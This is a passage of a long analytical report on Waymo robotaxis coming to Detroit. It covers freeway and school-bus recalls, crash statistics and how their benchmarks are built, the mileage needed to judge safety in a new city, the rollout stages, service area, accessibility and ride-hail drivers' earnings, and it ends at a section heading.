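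The history of the school-bus recall is a reason to run that test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. This resembles the hand-signal fault, in which the car also obeyed at first and then moved too soon. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymos because the violations had continued. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

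### Closed lanes and the freeway pause

Waymo has recalled its cars twice in a year for driving into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the first recall. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on May 18 drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard.

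Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Driverless freeway trips resumed on June 25, and all affected cars had the update by June 29.

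The problem came back in the fall, when eight cars had closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, for example, three entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 6 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo tightened its operating limits that day, but three more cars drove into a closure on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed Waymo's permit on November 11.

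The resulting recall, 26E086, has no permanent fix yet, so driverless freeway trips remain paused. Waymo had offered them in only five markets (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. California wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts its ban.

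| 2026 recall | Fault | Vehicles | State of the fix | Detroit's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on all cars when Waymo filed | Unclear, as they had specialists at the time |
| 26E035, June | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update finished June 29 | Not the Ojais; possibly some Jaguars |
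| 26E086, November | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development; no driverless freeway trips | Almost certainly covered |
| 26E087, November | Losing track of an officer's signal | 4,488 | Software update finished November 6 | Almost certainly covered |

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* gives the figure for the flood recall, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault. The June recall applied only to fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human, so it excluded the Ojais.

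Waymo called the California episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says that none of the 11 closed-lane cases in the fall caused a collision or injury. Its cars were driving more than 4 million driverless miles a week in February, so they probably covered at least 23 million between October 1 and November 9. That is about one incident per 2 million miles, which gives some support to Waymo's description. But most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane. A better measure would be how many closures the cars met and how many they handled correctly, which Waymo has not published.

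"Isolated" also poorly describes seven cars making the same mistake in one day. Human drivers misread cones too, but for different reasons, and the driver behind may notice the mistake. Waymos share their software, so if one misreads a layout, the next may well misread it too. Outside Ford Field, where police close streets with similar cones and patrol cars, several Waymos could turn into the same closed street within minutes, and two or three stopped together would be much harder to clear than one.

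### What the city could measure

Detroit can use its own emergency call records to assess how well Waymo handles stopped cars, police signals and emergency scenes, without waiting for a serious incident. It can ask Waymo for the other data it needs, but has little power to require the company to provide it.

The most useful figure is the time it takes to clear a stopped car, counted from the moment it blocks a lane until traffic can use the lane again. Waymo's logs should contain the start time, and if the logs aren't available, a dispatcher can use the time of the first emergency call. The city should record the slowest times as well as the average, which would hide long delays. If nine cars clear in one minute each and the tenth takes forty, the average is under five minutes. The city could also time how long the hotline takes to reach someone who can authorize manual mode. A few unannounced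 test calls on game nights would be enough to start.

Calls per thousand trips would show how often the cars need somebody's help. The city can count calls from the public and its own officers, but only Waymo knows the number of trips, including those with nobody inside. Early rates will be uncertain because the fleet is probably small. If there are no calls in *n* trips, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. After 500 trips without a call, that limit is 6 calls per thousand trips. Lowering it to 0.1 per thousand takes 30,000 trips without a call.

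To track repeat failures, an official would record each type of incident, the date Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and the rate per mile before and after. The categories should describe what happened on the street, such as "entered a closed lane" or "moved against an officer's signal", because Waymo may find a different software cause each time. Each incident could then look like a new problem with a new fix, even though the hazard to a road worker is the same.

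## What the crash statistics can show about Detroit

Detroit could measure blocked lanes and slow hotline calls within months. It will take much longer to find out whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people there than human drivers do, because injuries are rare and the fleet is probably small. For now, the evidence comes from five other metropolitan areas, all warmer than Detroit.

According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in those areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77 for the same places. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% below the human benchmark for those crashes.

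| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar across cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Much of the variation in how Waymo compares with human drivers therefore comes from the benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from the benchmark.

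Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt, including people outside its car. The largest difference in number is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. The percentage reduction is slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes, at 97%, compared with 96% at intersections. It is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

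### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data on passenger vehicles on surface streets, because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles without a human driver.

It then counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count the crashes of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate for each driver. Counting crashes instead would make the human rate look about half as high as it should.

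Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. The federal government estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it divides by 0.68, the human rate without this correction would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Humans probably underreport some of those too, which would make Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

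The last adjustment is for location. Dense neighborhoods tend to have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by its own share of driving there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i*) × (human crash rate in area *i*)

If Waymo drove 80% of its miles downtown, where human drivers had 5 injury crashes per million miles, and 20% in a suburb where they had 1, the human benchmark would be 4.2 injury crashes per million miles. The method does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could be unfair to Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do.

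### The "ten times safer" claim

Kast and Grainer told Detroit viewers that Waymo claims to be ten times safer than a human driver, and also gave the 95% figure. These don't match, because ten times safer would mean 90% fewer crashes, while Waymo describes its 95% as "20x fewer" serious crashes. For injury crashes of any severity, the human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's. The tenfold claim is therefore too low for serious crashes and too high for injury crashes overall.

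The larger number is also much less certain. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 predicted crashes and 3 actual ones. One more crash would have made the ratio of predicted to actual crashes about 14, and one fewer would have made it 29. If the benchmark is exactly right, a standard 95% interval for three crashes runs from about 7 to 94 times fewer than predicted.

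Small changes in the headline figure don't show much about safety. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers through December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer through March. This means the human crash rate went from 12.5 times Waymo's to about 17 times. The cars may have improved, but a handful of crashes could produce the same trend.

### What other studies have found

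Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their most recent paper there, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million rider-only miles and compared eleven types of crash with human rates. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarized the results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The group's earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. That is close to today's 82%, so the result for all injury crashes has been much steadier than the one for serious injuries.

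In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Liability claims reflect blame more closely than crash counts do, because someone has to seek payment from Waymo's side. But the injury result is based on only two claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate.

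The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many describe scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so the researchers judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each crash to police. They kept the crashes where the answer was clearly yes and those where it was uncertain.

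This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same regions had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million against 1.49. In seven of the Waymo crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Even if somebody was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 72% below the human rate.

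The IIHS and Waymo estimate similar reductions in injury crashes relative to human drivers, 81% and 82%, but their human benchmarks are very different. In San Francisco, the IIHS's human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since the IIHS averaged the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use most. The percentages are still similar because the IIHS also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes.

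Waymo's benchmark is better suited to estimating how human drivers would have done on the same streets, but it depends on more adjustments. For Detroit, both rates should come from the same method, because comparing the IIHS's rate of 0.28 for the cars with Waymo's 3.77 for human drivers would make the cars look about 13 times safer.

### What kinds of crashes remain

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) examines how the mix of crash types differs between automated cars and human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none. Jang used an AI model to sort federal crash narratives into the categories used in police data, then compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The main results cover cars with no one at the wheel.

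Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which incidents Jang counted. The share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

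The paper can show how automated cars' crashes differ, but not whether these cars crash less often. Its finding about turns is weaker than the one about single-vehicle crashes, because the federal data have no field for checking whether the AI model identified these turns correctly. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding even found turning accidents almost twice as likely with automated vehicles, though it included cars that only assist a human driver.

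Jang's most useful result may be that driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of them involved a car with nobody inside. Injuries occurred in 28% of the more serious automated crashes and 66% of those with human drivers. Among automated cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The reduction in injuries from empty cars benefits the public, but the figure for occupied cars is more relevant to someone deciding whether to ride.

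### Objections to the comparison

Waymo wrote most of the research about itself. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon argues that company safety dashboards can work as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that anyone can repeat its calculations using the federal crash reports and the files on its website. The IIHS study makes deliberate distortion of the crash counts less plausible, but it also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

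The companies also write the crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had done the striking, but Jang's AI model identified this from the narrative in only 7 of them. Human readers might do better, though they would be relying on the same text.

For a city deciding whether to welcome Waymo's cars, actual drivers are the right comparison, since those are the people the cars would replace. Some object that the average human driver is a poor standard because that average includes drunk and distracted people and those driving old cars without automatic braking. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" when it reported the IIHS result. Teoh and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to compare Waymo with how well people could drive, but they treat that as a separate question from how it compares with the way people do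 drive.

The age of the cars explains little of the difference. When Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for newer human-driven cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, which Waymo estimates are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

Professional drivers might be a harder benchmark for Waymo to beat. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's driverless cars with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it covered only about a million driverless miles, too few for a firm conclusion. Waymo says no public data would allow the same comparison today across many cities and types of crash.

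Deaths are even harder to assess because Waymo has not driven enough miles to test a separate rate for fatal crashes, so it does not report one. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found one death in the Phoenix-area reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after a passing car hit him and drove off. A count that ignores fault should include this crash, even though Waymo may have done nothing wrong.

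The 271 million miles also combine every version of the "Waymo Driver" software since 2020. Waymo argues that splitting the total by version would leave too few crashes to compare. About a third of the miles date from 2026, so old software does not dominate. A larger limitation for Detroit is the lack of crash data on the Ojai van's sixth-generation system. Of the 648 Waymo crashes that Jang collected from June 2025 to April 2026, about 99% involved a single fifth-generation version. The published record is therefore mostly about the Jaguar, but the Ojai is more likely to be driving empty in Detroit.

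Another objection is that crash rates per mile don't account for how many miles people travel. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) noted that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025, and warned that robotaxis could draw riders from public transit. But in 2024 Waymo drove only about 0.1% as many miles as people did on the region's surface streets, too few for any effect, good or bad, to show in the city's injury totals.

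But the point about transit is sound. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but the relevant measure is how much human driving each Waymo mile replaces. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, each Waymo mile has to replace at least 0.18 miles of human driving to reduce injuries. A ride that replaces an Uber trip should easily meet that threshold, even with some empty driving between passengers, but one that replaces a bus trip would not, because the bus still runs.

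### Does the record apply to Detroit?

Atlanta is the best reason to expect that Waymo's safety record might carry over to Detroit. Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis only this year, and its injury rate there was close to its rate elsewhere. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) pointed out that Waymo has driven far fewer miles in Atlanta than in the other cities. Even so, 8.6 million miles is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large difference between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers.

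None of the five areas has much snow, and Waymo acknowledges that neither its crash data nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS data were on wet roads. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to operate. It would be reasonable to expect a similar record on a dry October afternoon in Corktown, but there is little basis for estimating Waymo's record there in January.

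Detroit's road design may also leave Waymo less room to improve on human drivers. By Waymo's figures, nearly half of the injury crashes it avoided would have been at intersections, where human drivers often misjudge a left turn across traffic. The Michigan left moves many of those turns away from the intersection, which may already prevent some of these crashes.

Waymo's winter pauses could also skew the comparison in its favor, because only the human crash rate would include driving in the worst winter weather. A fair Detroit benchmark would leave out the hours when Waymo paused, but annual mileage figures can't be broken down by hour.

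### How an insurer would weigh a new city

Insurers face the same problem when they have to set a price before a city has any record. Jang's pricing paper starts from a standard method called credibility weighting, which combines a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

estimate = *Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate)

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the number of miles driven in the city. *K* is larger when more of the variation in the figures comes from luck rather than from real differences between cities. As *w* grows, *Z* approaches 1, so the estimate relies more on local experience.

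| City | Reported crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Weight *Z* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These rates cover every crash Waymo had to report to the federal government, including minor ones, so they are much higher than the injury rates. Jang also had to estimate the mileage from Waymo's published milestones. Austin's high rate gets a weight of only 0.12, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average of 5.59.

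The weights in the table imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. After 800,000 driverless miles in Detroit, *Z* would be 0.8 / 56.8, or about 1.4%. Even if the cars had no reportable crashes in that distance, an insurer using this formula would lower its estimate only from 5.59 to about 5.51.

Jang then tries to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. A small neural network compares street layouts, population and past human crashes, and gives each pair of cities a similarity score of up to 1. Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix. The model's median forecast for Denver is 0.98 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.94.

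That forecast looks far too low. All four existing cities have rates above 0.98, and three are above the top of the interval. The likely reason is that the paper's formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, which the full model includes. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about 6.1. Including it raises the Denver forecast to roughly 6 per million, close to the average of the existing cities. This correction is rough because it ignores the uncertainty in both the original forecast and the multiplier.

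Jang tested the similarity scores by predicting each of the four cities from the other three. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than a single average for all, but the scores added no clear benefit. Simulations suggest that detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities. Waymo already serves 15 but gives mileage for only five areas on its safety page.

Another problem for a city like Detroit is that the model's weather inputs cover rain and fog but not snow, so Denver can have similar weather values to Phoenix even in February.

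### How many miles Detroit needs

Neither Waymo nor the IIHS has published a benchmark for human drivers in Detroit. The five-area figure of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles can be used instead, though Detroit's true rate could be well above or below it.

Assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per million miles. The chance of having none in *m* million miles is then e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.77 after a clean record, that chance has to be no more than 5% at a rate of 3.77:

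e^(−3.77*m*) = 0.05, so *m* = 3.00 / 3.77 ≈ 0.8 million miles

Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day each would take about 400 days to cover 800,000 miles, and 200 cars would take about 40. The fleet sizes and the daily mileage are guesses. Waymo has not said how many cars it has in Detroit. Its cars averaged nearly twice that daily mileage across all cities in February, but a test for employees may be less busy.

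| Stand-in for Detroit's human rate | Miles needed with no injury crash | Days for 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 (Phoenix) | 1.5 million | 770 |
| 3.77 (five areas) | 0.8 million | 400 |
| 6.71 (San Francisco) | 0.45 million | 220 |

Even very safe cars could easily fail this test. If Waymo's true rate in Detroit is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of no injury crash in 800,000 miles is e^(−0.67 × 0.8), or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of at least one, for example if another driver hits a stopped Waymo from behind. With exactly one crash, the cars would need to drive about 1.26 million miles in total to pass, which would take the same fleet roughly 630 days.

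If Waymo's cars have one injury crash in their first 500,000 miles in Detroit, news outlets could accurately report a rate of 2 per million miles, three times Waymo's average elsewhere. But the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.05 to 11 per million, so the cars could be far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers.

Crash rates from a city's first driverless miles can mislead. In Waymo's first 555,000 driverless miles in Austin, it had two crashes that the IIHS judged potentially reportable to police, which put its rate 3% above the human rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles there, its injury crash rate was 84% below Waymo's benchmark. The two results measure different kinds of crashes, but the first, based on only two crashes, was not strong evidence that the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

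Crash statistics from Detroit alone cannot realistically show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Human drivers are responsible for more than 36,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to The National Law Review, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to about 0.011 deaths per million miles. To show a lower rate in Detroit, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 266 million miles without a death, which would take twenty cars about 365 years.

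The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a rough guide to the rate downtown. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in the cities they studied, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate the test would still take about 186 years. Evidence about deaths will have to come from Waymo's whole fleet, and Detroit will have to judge how well it applies there.

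Even the injury test would take a long time in snow. If a tenth of the fleet's miles were on snow-covered streets, twenty cars would need about eleven years to drive 800,000 miles on them. People probably crash more often in snow, which would reduce the miles needed, but nobody has published the human crash rate for snow-covered streets in Detroit.

An outsider can count Waymo's Detroit crashes in the federal reports but cannot turn them into a rate without the local mileage.

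With that figure, residents could detect a high injury-crash rate much sooner than they could confirm a low one. At a true rate of 0.67 per million miles, the chance of three or more injury crashes in the first 800,000 miles is less than 2%. At the human rate of 3.77, it is about 58%. Three such crashes would be good reason to doubt that Waymo's record in Phoenix and San Francisco applies to Detroit.

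## Opening the service to riders, and the effect on paid drivers

Waymo will have to decide whether to carry the public in Detroit long before crash data from the city can inform that decision. It has already opened its service in 15 other cities, so the remaining steps are predictable, though not their dates.

### From employees to anyone with the app

Waymo opens its service to employees first, then to people it invites from a sign-up list, then to anyone who downloads the app. Detroiters have been able to join the list since November 2025. Waymo uses invitations partly to ration a small fleet. In April, Axios reported that Waymo invites riders on a rolling basis in new cities until it has added cars and expanded charging, servicing and maintenance.

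| Step | Dallas | Denver | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides for employees | Late 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| First invited riders | February 24, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | No date given |
| Open to anyone | August 4, 2026 | No date given at launch | No date given |

In Dallas, the employee stage lasted roughly three months. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* (2026) reported that only "select riders" would get invitations at first. Waymo opened the app to everyone 23 weeks later. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people from the waitlist, an average of about 930 new riders a day, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many people were still waiting, or for how long.

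Denver moved faster at the start. Waymo announced on July 8 that driverless rides for employees would begin soon, and invited the first members of the public eight weeks later. Tens of thousands of people had signed up there by then, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

Detroit's first invitations would have gone out around December 1 if Waymo had moved as fast as it did in Denver, and would go out in early January if it moves at the pace it did in Dallas. Sam Abuelsamid, the Telemetry analyst, expected a limited service by the end of 2026 and a general opening early in 2027, if the testing went smoothly. Waymo has refused to give a date. As of December 5 there was no sign that it had invited anyone.

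The first half of Abuelsamid's forecast could still come true, but the second half looks optimistic. If Waymo invited its first Detroit riders at the end of December and then took as long as it did in Dallas, the app would open to everyone in June. Snow might delay it further, but Waymo may not insist on a full winter of tests first, since it was still testing in winter conditions in Denver after opening there. Jake Tretter, the Waymo manager in Novi, told Schwab that building people's trust slowly is easier than losing it and trying to regain it.

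The simplest way to check whether a reported opening includes everyone is for someone unconnected to Waymo to create a new account and request a ride downtown.

### Why Waymo starts with a small area

Tretter told Schwab that Waymo would begin in the dense center, where the most people would use the service, and expand as it added cars. A few cars spread over a huge area would mean very long waits.

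A rough calculation shows how much the area matters. Assume that free cars are scattered at random over *A* square miles of gridded streets and that the nearest free car takes each request. If *f* cars are free, the average drive to the passenger is about

distance = 0.63 × √(*A* / *f*) miles

Assume also that the cars average 15 miles an hour including stops, that 40 people an hour request a ride, and that a ride takes 12.5 minutes. A car is busy while it drives to the passenger as well as during the ride, so

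*f* = fleet − 40 × (pickup time + 12.5) / 60

where the pickup time is in minutes. With 20 cars in 10 square miles, half the fleet is free at any moment. The nearest free car is then 0.63 miles away on average and arrives in 2.5 minutes. The other rows come from solving the two equations together, with 139 square miles as the area of the whole city.

| Fleet | Area (square miles) | Cars free | Average pickup time |
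|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 50 | 7 | 6.6 minutes |
| 20 | 139 | – | The queue keeps growing |
| 40 | 139 | 28 | 5.6 minutes |

Twenty cars can handle only about 35 of the 40 requests an hour across the whole city, because they would spend too much time driving to passengers. Doubling the fleet solves the problem only if demand stays the same, but a larger area would normally bring more requests and longer rides. Waits would also be longer than these averages whenever requests come in a rush, as they would after a Lions game.

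Waymo could make its waiting times look good by keeping the service area small. Once the service opens, anyone judging it should consider the size of that area as well as the waiting times, and count the requests for which the app offers no car.

### Who lives outside the map

The neighborhoods Waymo has named are all within a few miles of downtown. They do not include most of Detroit's east and west sides or any suburb except Hamtramck. Riders cannot book a trip that starts or ends outside the service area, so a nurse who lives in Brightmoor, on the city's northwestern edge, and works at a Midtown hospital could not take Waymo to or from work. Downtown and Midtown already have a streetcar, and downtown also has an elevated train, while the outer neighborhoods have neither.

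Waymo could take a long time to expand to Brightmoor. More than a year after Waymo arrived in Atlanta, its service area there was 65 square miles, according to *Waymo's First Year in Atlanta Draws Riders, Concerns From Drivers* (Cook, 2026). That area would cover less than half of Detroit.

The airport is another gap, since it is about 20 miles southwest of downtown and the usual route is a freeway. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that Waymo would not say how long the pause in freeway rides would last. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon called airports "a huge fraction of the value" that Waymo can unlock, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Even without a pause, Waymo tends to add airport and freeway routes late. When it opened to everyone in Dallas, it was still testing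 at the Love Field airport terminals and had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

### What a ride might cost

Waymo has not announced fares for Detroit. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its trips averaged $19.69, 13% more than Uber's $17.47 and 27% more than Lyft's $15.47, according to data from the price-comparison company Obi in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. The gap had been narrowing.

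Waymo's fares may eventually have to fall to about $1 a mile. Gridwise (2026), a company that analyzes gig drivers' trips and earnings, cited an S&P Global projection that robotaxis would probably need to charge that little to be profitable on a large scale, compared with about $3.25 a mile for a human driver. At $1 a mile, Waymo would be useful to many more Detroiters, and human drivers would find it much harder to compete.

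### Disabled and older riders

The Ojai van has a roomy cabin, Braille labels, controls that work with screen readers, and a built-in seat handle for getting in and out. Some blind passengers see the lack of a driver as an advantage. Julia Cardenas, who leads the National Federation of the Blind's San Diego chapter, said in Waymo's September announcement that she never knows whether a ride-hail driver will turn away her dog. An official of AARP Florida, which represents older people, welcomed the cars as an option for people who no longer want to drive.

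None of these features lets a person ride while seated in a wheelchair, which requires a ramp or lift and straps to hold the chair in place. It is unclear whether Waymo will offer a vehicle with this equipment in Detroit. Someone who can move to a car seat still has to get the wheelchair into the van without a driver to fold and lift it. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, said more generally in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". Federal law may not require Waymo to offer wheelchair-accessible rides. Another edition of The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reported an appeals court ruling that Lyft does not have to offer them nationwide, though a company that runs its own fleet might be in a different legal position.

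Detroit has already tried automated vehicles for these riders. From June 2024 to June 2025 the city ran Accessibili-D, a free shuttle for residents who were disabled or over 62. May Mobility, an automated-vehicle company, was its partner. Three vehicles, two of them wheelchair-accessible, served 128 stops in 11 square miles of southeast Detroit. City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025) gives these results:

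- more than 4,000 rides
- over 600 people enrolled, of whom 150 rode
- 96% of trips by repeat users
- an average wait of 10 minutes
- a 5.0-star rating across more than 700 reviews

The people who used the shuttle evidently valued it, since they took about 27 rides each, mostly to private homes, shops and medical appointments. But three-quarters of those who enrolled never rode, and the rating does not reflect their reasons. The trial was also expensive. Its $2.4 million contract works out at up to $600 a ride, although some of that money presumably covered one-time startup costs.

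With three free cars in 11 square miles, the formula above gives a pickup time of about 5 minutes, half the wait that the shuttle's riders experienced. The comparison is loose because the shuttle picked people up at fixed stops and may have driven slowly, but it suggests that Waymo's real waits could be well above the figures in the table.

The trial doesn't show how disabled riders would manage in a Waymo with no staff aboard, because a safety operator was always there to help them and to take control of the vehicle. The city hoped to bring back a long-term shuttle service in late 2025, but it is unclear whether it did.

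### Endorsements from Waymo's partners

Several of the local groups that have welcomed Waymo have ties to it. The Epilepsy Foundation of Michigan, whose president praised the company when it announced its plans, is a Waymo partner, according to *Waymo driverless ride-hailing service is coming to Motown* (Payne, 2025). The Urban League, whose president commented to Kast and Grainer on the start of driverless testing, is also a partner. It is unclear what the partnerships involve or whether Waymo gives the groups money.

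Best Buddies of Michigan, which works with people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, endorsed the service through a Waymo press release. Its director of mission advancement, Jonathan Ganci, said that transportation is often the largest barrier to participants' finding and keeping jobs, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Waymo autonomous vehicles hitting Detroit streets*. These groups know their members' needs, even if they partner with Waymo, so their statements are good evidence that people need rides. They are weaker evidence that Waymo will provide rides at a price and in places that suit those people.

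### What drivers in Atlanta report

Atlanta has had Waymos since June 2025, and its ride-hail drivers say the cars have cut their earnings. CBS News' *Atlanta Uber drivers say Waymo robotaxis are cutting into earnings* quotes Richard Feinburg, who drives for most of his income, as putting his loss at "10 to 30%, depending on the day". In Fox 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half*, other drivers said their earnings had halved in a year.

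Uber and Waymo said at the launch that they expected the cars to handle mainly short trips, which they suggested drivers often found less desirable. Feinburg also disputed this, saying that changes in Uber's pricing have made short trips some of the most profitable. If he is right, the same could happen in Detroit, because nearly every trip inside a small downtown area is short.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members report lower pay, longer gaps between rides and fewer fares. It wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants, a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, limits on the number of cars, and more data. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* also reported that the union has no combined figures to support these reports, only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a chat group. The union's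 organizer accepted that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could explain part of the decline.

### What the earnings data show

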